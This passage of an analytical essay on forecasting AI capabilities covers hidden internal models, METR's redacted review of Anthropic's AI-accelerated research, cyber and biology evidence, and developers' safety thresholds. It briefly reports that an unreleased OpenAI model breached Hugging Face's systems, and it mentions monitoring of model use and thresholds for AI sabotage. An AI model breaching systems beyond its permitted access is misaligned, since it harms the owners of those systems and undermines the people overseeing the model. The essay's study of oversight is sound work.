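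Private testing also gives a company data. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other kinds of task. A forecaster would have been wrong to read the higher score as a sign of general progress.

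A published score may come from a different model than the one people can use. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. In the same statement, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena promised to change its rules and add the version that Meta had released.

By April 2026 Arena had stricter rules for unreleased models. A company must confirm in writing that the model it is testing is identical to the one it intends to release. If the public can't use the model within two weeks of its score appearing, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until the public version can be tested. These rules address the Llama 4 problem, but they don't by themselves address the 26 versions whose scores were never made public. That is why Singh and colleagues had asked the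 site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions to, for example, three at a time.

### Models that exist before the public sees them

Withholding systems usually makes AI look less capable than it is. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. AI researchers were answering Grace's second survey in the summer of 2022, so some of them were predicting what AI would do in the 2030s while a model much stronger than any they could try was nearly finished. The version of ChatGPT that amazed people that November ran on a model older than GPT-4.

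*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 essay by Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, argued that companies were using their best systems internally while governments and the public judged AI by weaker ones, and that this had become a policy problem. The Olympiad models of the previous month were an example.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described its hacking ability, but gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Most people therefore had to rely on what Anthropic and these partners reported about the capability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public that month.

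A constant delay between internal and public models makes every date late but leaves the apparent speed of progress unchanged. A changing delay distorts the speed as well. Suppose companies release models two months after finishing them at the start of a year and six months after finishing them at the end. The public then sees only

12 − (6 − 2) = 8 months

of progress in a year, and concludes that AI is improving a third more slowly than it is. If the delay shrinks from six months to two, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12, and may think AI has sped up when only the release schedule has changed.

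The trend in Anthropic's models looks different when internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks adding recent internal models rules this out and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The internal scores come from an outside assessment that METR published in November 2026.

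### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

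METR's access was unusually good but limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves, and had not asked to. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

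That interval doesn't cover every choice in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's two explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted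 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the information was valuable to the company and might help its competitors speed up.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The public can still see the benchmark estimate of 1.9, which is almost the same as METR's overall judgment, but has much less evidence for two claims that matter more to forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

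METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Seeing all the evidence therefore wouldn't have settled the matter, and outside experts who read the same material might have disagreed with METR.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment, so its incentives matter. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

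Some redactions are less serious. Those in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which Sato of METR listed in a LessWrong comment, covered parts of a safety checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of them changed METR's conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

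The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but still misleading, because a reader would not have learned how close the estimate was to two or that the company thought the true figure might already be higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and found that the report had understated the acceleration.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

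Anthropic's earlier risk report, published in February, relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but gave the public only summaries of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the use of the survey, citing the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redaction. Checking the report for redactions would not have revealed how much evidence was missing, because a company doesn't need to redact evidence that it leaves out.

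Anthropic's reassurances about Mythos Preview had a similar weakness. The company attributed the improvements it could identify to human researchers rather than to help from AI. It said its interviews with those researchers were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were confidential.

### Harmless findings are easier to publish

Security concerns affect which capabilities the public can examine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe them in detail and experts could check them.

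In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and that they have restricted access to the findings. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so somebody else could find them too. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, which is a good reason both to warn people to change their systems and to withhold the method.

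If companies usually follow this practice, the public record will be predictably biased. Outsiders will be able to examine attacks on proposed or weakened schemes but will see only brief announcements, or nothing, about attacks on real ones. In the autumn of 2026, anyone who judged AI's abilities in cryptography from the published attacks alone would have underestimated them.

Partial disclosure also does harm, because some people who know that something is broken, but not what, will assume the worst. The US government first referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies explained where they had come from. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

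The companies' December announcement has outside support. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is strong evidence that the weaknesses are real, but the public still doesn't know how long the models ran, how many attempts failed or how much the researchers helped.

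### A survey that depended on what companies reported

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters about AI in 2025, asking them to predict benchmark scores and other measures of progress. The results for several of these measures depended as much on what developers reported as on what their systems could do.

In one question, forecasters predicted the best score on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. The median forecast was 62%, which was 20 percentage points below the best reported score of 82%. One reason for the low forecasts was that some forecasters expected companies not to report their results, so part of the error was about how open companies would be rather than how capable AI would be.

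Suppose a forecaster expected the best model to reach 85% but gave a 40% chance that companies would stop reporting, which would leave an old score of 55% as the latest public result. Their average expectation for the reported score would be

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 55 = 73%.

A forecaster asked for a median should still answer 85%, since a report is more likely than not. If the chance of no report rose from 40% to 60%, the correct median would drop to 55%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI hadn't changed. The survey's 62% could reflect many such judgments about reporting, so it doesn't show how well the group understood hacking ability unless each person also said whether they expected companies to report.

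The forecasting question on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, resolved on the score of one model. Other models that may have been stronger had no result on the test. The reported score is therefore only a minimum for what AI could do in 2025, and a higher forecast may have been right about the best model.

The survey also asked what risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, and OpenAI alone decided the answer. A company can raise a model's rating because the model has become more capable, or because the company has become more cautious or changed its definitions. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent met that standard. A forecaster could have predicted this rating correctly while being wrong about the agent's abilities.

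OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk category when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. Models could still persuade people, but forecasts about persuasion could no longer be checked against an official rating. The loss of the Loebner Prize caused a similar problem for the question about weakly general AI, but in this case OpenAI, the developer the forecasts were about, removed the measure itself.

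In the same survey, forecasters' predictions for Cybench were too low because they expected secrecy. On RE-Bench, the recorded outcome may have been too low because tests were missing. On risk levels, OpenAI's decisions determined the outcome. A single ranking of the 421 forecasters therefore reflects these effects as well as their knowledge of AI.

### What developers now have to disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. No law requires companies to follow it.

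| | Unreleased models | Test methods | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | At release, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | State officials for internal use, the public for released models |
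| EU Code of Practice | Signatories assess risks during development and report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release | The report describes the tests and includes random samples of inputs and outputs | The AI Office; the public gets summaries only where they are needed to deal with the risks |
| STREAM | No duty to report on them | Reports should say which version was tested, how testers elicited its abilities, how they graded answers and how people did on the same test | Anyone who reads the developer's report |

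California's SB 53 and the EU's rules are more useful to regulators than to forecasters. Under SB 53, California may receive a summary of a model's risks months before release, but the summary isn't public, so nobody could use it to resolve a forecasting question. The EU's AI Office receives far more detail than California about how companies run their tests, but it usually gets the full report only when the model is about to go on sale.

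SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's arrangement with Anthropic was similar, but METR had read the missing passages and could say whether its conclusions depended on them. Under SB 53, the public gets only the company's explanation.

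STREAM comes closest to what someone comparing two scores needs, because an elicitation gap is easier to spot when a report gives the model version and the testers' methods. It would not reveal a test that a company ran and never mentioned, so a company could follow it and still run ten good tests and report only the best one in full detail.

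## When does counting latent capability overstate the risk?

Even a complete and honest test report shows only what a model did on a test. A model may answer virology questions better than virologists, but a person using it may still be unable to do the laboratory work. Someone who can do the work may not want to harm anyone, or may be unable to get the materials.

The best argument for waiting for demonstrations is that practical skill or the motive to cause harm may be scarce. If either is, better advice from a model changes little, and anyone who treats its test score as a measure of danger will overstate the risk.

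### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested how much language models help beginners with real laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. Participants got goals but no instructions. Three core tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus.

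The second group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. At first these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using such models.

Five people with the internet alone (6.6%) and four with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half.

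The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose somebody had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and then learned only that the result was not statistically significant. A test at the 5% level misses the doubling 64% of the time and correctly finds nothing 95% of the time, so the probability of a doubling should fall from 50% to

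0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

The partial results are more informative. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them reached 21 of those steps. The pooled estimate calls for some caution because they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Still, the results fit a modest benefit much better than a large one, at least for these models and these users.

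The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

Models help beginners much more on written tests than in the lab. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in 2026 that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without them, but less accurate than the models alone. The novices failed to use some of the models' ability even when no lab work was involved. Real novices would face this elicitation gap too, so an estimate of what novices could do with a model should not correct for it.

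### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These are the median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
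| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and the Institute calls the differences between them noisy.

The virologists' main mistake was expecting almost a third of beginners to succeed without any help from AI. They expected the models to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. These ratios of medians are crude, but the virologists' ratio was nearer to the pooled estimate of 1.4, so it's not clear that the superforecasters understood the models better.

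This group overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, whereas the earlier group in Section 3 badly underestimated how soon AI would match a top team on the virology test. Raising every forecast about AI and biology to correct the earlier group's error would have made this group's error worse.

The Institute also asked about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

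These are small changes for a result that surprised most of the respondents. Their answers about imaginary future trials help explain why. If 5% of people with models completed the core tasks, the median risk was 0.3%. At 25% it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. That is close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02% × (percentage of novices who succeed).

On this reading, about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate doesn't depend on how well novices do with AI. It would come from things like laboratory accidents and people who already have the skills. A fivefold rise in novices' success would therefore only about double the total. The split is rough because the formula is fitted to three medians, but these forecasters clearly didn't treat laboratory skill as the only obstacle.

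### What Mythos added

Hacking needs no laboratory, and many people already do it for money, so the gap between what a model can do and what actually happens might be smaller. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, urged governments to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

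Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks separately at finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. An attacker needs both skills. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it, for example to run one's own code on somebody else's machine.

There is good evidence of a jump in exploitation ability. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

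The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and a bigger search finds more flaws even if the model is no better. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms.

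Crediting the whole spring surge to Mythos would overstate how much the new model added. The same evidence suggests that people had been underestimating older models, which may have been able to find many of these flaws if somebody had paid for the search. Epoch AI thinks the new model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, both of which save human time.

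The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the Institute couldn't determine whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

### Twice as many flaws

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). It also says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%.

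A steady share sounds reassuring, but it means that attacks grow as fast as the list of flaws:

1.4% × 50,000 = 700; 1.4% × 100,000 = 1,400.

The share was in fact higher a year earlier. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws has therefore risen, but more slowly than the number of published ones. Two other counts, which Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* and Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, point the same way:

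| Who counted | Published flaws | Flaws known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 100,222 by mid-November 2026, about double the 2025 total | 884 in 2025; 1,363 by mid-November 2026 |
| Cisco Talos, using a US government list for exploited flaws | Up 105% on a year earlier | Up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January 2026; 10,740 in August | 127 in all of 2025; 141 in the first eight months of 2026 |

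The share can also stay steady while the pace of exploitation changes within the year. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, or about 80 a month. If VulnCheck used the same method for its November total, it added 868 more in the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month. The share barely moved because publications sped up too.

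The 1.4% also mixes old and new flaws. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited by the number published in the same period, so the result is not the share of new flaws that were exploited. Fewer than half of the 884 flaws it listed in 2025 had been published under that year's numbering (VulnCheck, 2026). The website Zero Day Clock does not calculate this ratio, on the grounds that more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the published total without any change in attacks.

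Garrity has better evidence for the sceptics. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, although there were far more new flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Garrity concludes that the warnings about AI went further than the evidence supported, but accepts that the risk is real and that exploitation often comes months or years after publication.

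I would put less weight on the 14. Defenders look for flaws to fix them before anyone attacks, so a successful search would produce a low rate of exploitation. That rate is weak evidence of what criminals could do with the same model and a flaw nobody else had found.

The record of attacks is incomplete as well. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a program that stores medical records, and watched attackers start exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of publication. As of 4 December, the US government's list of exploited flaws included none of the five (Baines 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). Without the decoys, these flaws might have seemed harmless. Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would not measure the damage from the attacks.

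### Can a quiet year refute a forecast?

Miles Brundage forecast that in 2025 AI would become capable of causing a very serious incident (Section 5). Taylor graded the forecast "likely false" because Taylor saw no strong sign that it was true.

How much a year without visible incidents counts against such a forecast depends on *h*, the chance that the capability, if it existed, would have caused one in that time. Section 3's formula for missing demonstrations applies, with *h* in place of *q*.

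Suppose the capability was 50% likely to exist. If *h* is 2%, because few people want to cause a disaster and most who try fail, the probability falls only to 49.5%. If *h* is 60%, it falls to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but *h* is probably much higher for ordinary cybercrime than for biological weapons, because many more people attempt it.

Anyone who defends the forecast by saying that we learn almost nothing from a quiet year because *h* is tiny must also accept that the capability, though real, had only a tiny chance of causing a disaster that year. A 2% chance of hundreds of deaths is still worth a lot of effort to prevent. But people who hear a forecast of "really dangerous AI capabilities", as Brundage put it, may well think it means that a disaster is likely, which is a very different claim.

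The Active Site trial is better evidence about Brundage's forecast than the lack of a disaster, because it tested models from 2025 directly. It is evidence against the forecast if the forecast is about beginners in a laboratory, but not if it is about skilled hackers. Brundage didn't specify an effort budget, so I think "unresolved" would have been a fairer grade than "likely false".

### What waiting would miss

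The trial's results were already old when Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, since the trial had finished in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for the best models. The forecasters who knew the results expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may be right, but they were predicting the effect of models that didn't exist yet, and no published repeat has tested their forecasts.

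Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with laboratory training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and needs much less help to become dangerous. When Anthropic had biologists with doctorates plan for a catastrophic scenario on paper, those with AI models scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. As of mid-2026, there seems to have been no published trial of experienced biologists using AI in a laboratory, so it remains unclear how much AI would help the group that many people worry about most with laboratory work.

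The hardest objection to answer is that rare disasters leave almost no record until they happen. Suppose we tried to find out by waiting whether the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% or 1.5%, the two figures from the expert survey in Section 3. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is

0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97% at the lower risk; 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86% at the higher one.

Ten quiet years would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.13. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would end the decade 53% sure of the lower one.

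That is a strong argument against waiting for harm to occur, but it doesn't justify treating a test score as the harm. Active Site tested a step between the score and the harm without endangering anyone, and learned more in eight weeks than it would have from a decade of watching for epidemics. Running the same trial with current models and experienced biologists would be even more useful.

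## How should safety rules act on a capability that has not been demonstrated?

A developer usually has to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone has run a trial like Active Site's on it. At that point the developer knows what the model did on some tests, how hard the testers tried and how fast recent models have improved. A safety rule has to specify how much of this evidence is enough to act on.

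A safety rule can use one of three standards of proof. Under a *demonstration standard*, the developer acts once it has seen a model do the dangerous thing. Under a *rule-out standard*, it acts unless it can show that the model lacks the ability. Under an *expectation standard*, it acts when it predicts that models will soon have the ability, even if current ones probably don't.

Suppose the model in the compiler story could write a dangerous hacking tool instead of a compiler. The demonstration standard applies from June, when a team inside the laboratory gets a working tool, because the developer would know about it without a public demonstration. The rule-out standard applies from January, because the single careless attempt in March rules out very little. The expectation standard could apply the previous autumn, if the laboratory predicted what the model it was training would be able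 to do.

### What the developers' policies require

Most companies' safety policies use capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but a threshold doesn't settle what to do when test results are unclear. The wording differs among Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the version that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

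| Policy | Operative words | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model can keep the lower safeguards if it is "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds | Rule-out |
| Anthropic, July 2026, on AI speeding up AI research | The company must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress | Demonstration or expectation |
| Anthropic, July 2026, on sabotage by AI systems | It is "plausible" that the systems could carry it out | Rule-out |
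| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards must come before the release of models that "reach" the "High" level | Demonstration, as written |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026, on warnings | A critical level "may be reached" before the next full assessment | Expectation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026, on release | The assessment "indicates" that a model has reached a level | Demonstration |

No company uses one standard for all its safety decisions. Google DeepMind examines a model more closely when it expects a capability, but it decides what it may release based on something closer to demonstration. OpenAI uses the word "reach" without specifying how sure it has to be that a model has a capability, and in practice it has acted without proof.

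Anthropic's policy has changed most. From October 2024 it required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far from the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It still recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but says it can't commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace.

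In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its critical levels. They cover significant risks that could appear earlier, so the company can respond before the most severe risks arise. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Two precautions about biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons.

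In Anthropic's trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. The trial tested only planning, so it didn't show that anyone could make a weapon. But the result made it hard to argue that the model was "sufficiently far away".

The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also rewards people who find ways around them and exempts some trusted users. It has tightened the security of the model's parameters as well.

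The Active Site trial, in which beginners could use Claude Opus 4, later found no clear benefit on the core laboratory tasks. This doesn't make the decision a mistake. The trial's margin of error included a 2.5-fold benefit, so a tester who had seen the result still could not have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold.

A better criticism is that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat involves large numbers of people getting past the filters, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public model than through theft. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but a strict test for when to act protects people less if the company can relax the required safeguards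 just before the test applies.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level for biology, without definitive evidence that it had. OpenAI later recalled that in June, as its models approached that level, it had described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and tighter security. The agent came with extra training to refuse dangerous requests and with classifiers that ran all the time.

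*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework behind this decision, approves of the general direction of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Treating a model as dangerous determines when safeguards are required, but not how effective they must be.

The same critique contains an argument for waiting. If people can use a model only through the company's own service, the company can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. The argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology, because one successful release of a contagious virus could be a disaster by itself.

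### When OpenAI's precaution was followed by confirmation

In 2026 OpenAI faced the question again over cybersecurity, and this time it had an answer within weeks. On 7 August it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI still required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until they could meet the new requirements. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

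In September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before tightening its controls, Astra would have spent several more weeks under weaker ones.

OpenAI also cites another event as a reason for its slowdown, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training. A different unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach demonstrated a capability, so the episode doesn't show how much OpenAI would have done about a capability that a model only "may" have.

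### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is about the speed of progress, so no single test can show that a model has crossed it. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

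"Doubling" means making two years of progress in one. If normal progress multiplies effective compute (see Section 5) by 9 in a year, a doubled rate multiplies it by

9 × 9 = 81.

Meeting the threshold takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

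On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the filing based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed from current models. A document dated the day before said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the document assessed a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

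Using expectations makes sense here because benchmark scores measure models based on research done months earlier. A company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will find out late. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Outsiders can't check a private forecast. Zinner points out that the filing gives no figure or date for the expected acceleration and doesn't identify the future models. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. A company could therefore decide whether to declare a threshold met based on what suits it.

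Some people thought the declaration was late. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's public findings, in a personal post titled *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by mid-July. Both views could be right, since they concern dates almost four months apart.

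Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The policy's plans include keeping detailed records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing ambitious research on security. An outside reviewer must also examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. Anthropic promises to delay development if it can't make a strong safety argument, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

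On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures that went further:

- The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.
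- It has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

It's unclear how much the threshold contributed to the training delay. Amodei said the delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety and was not a response to any specific incident. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also under growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners.

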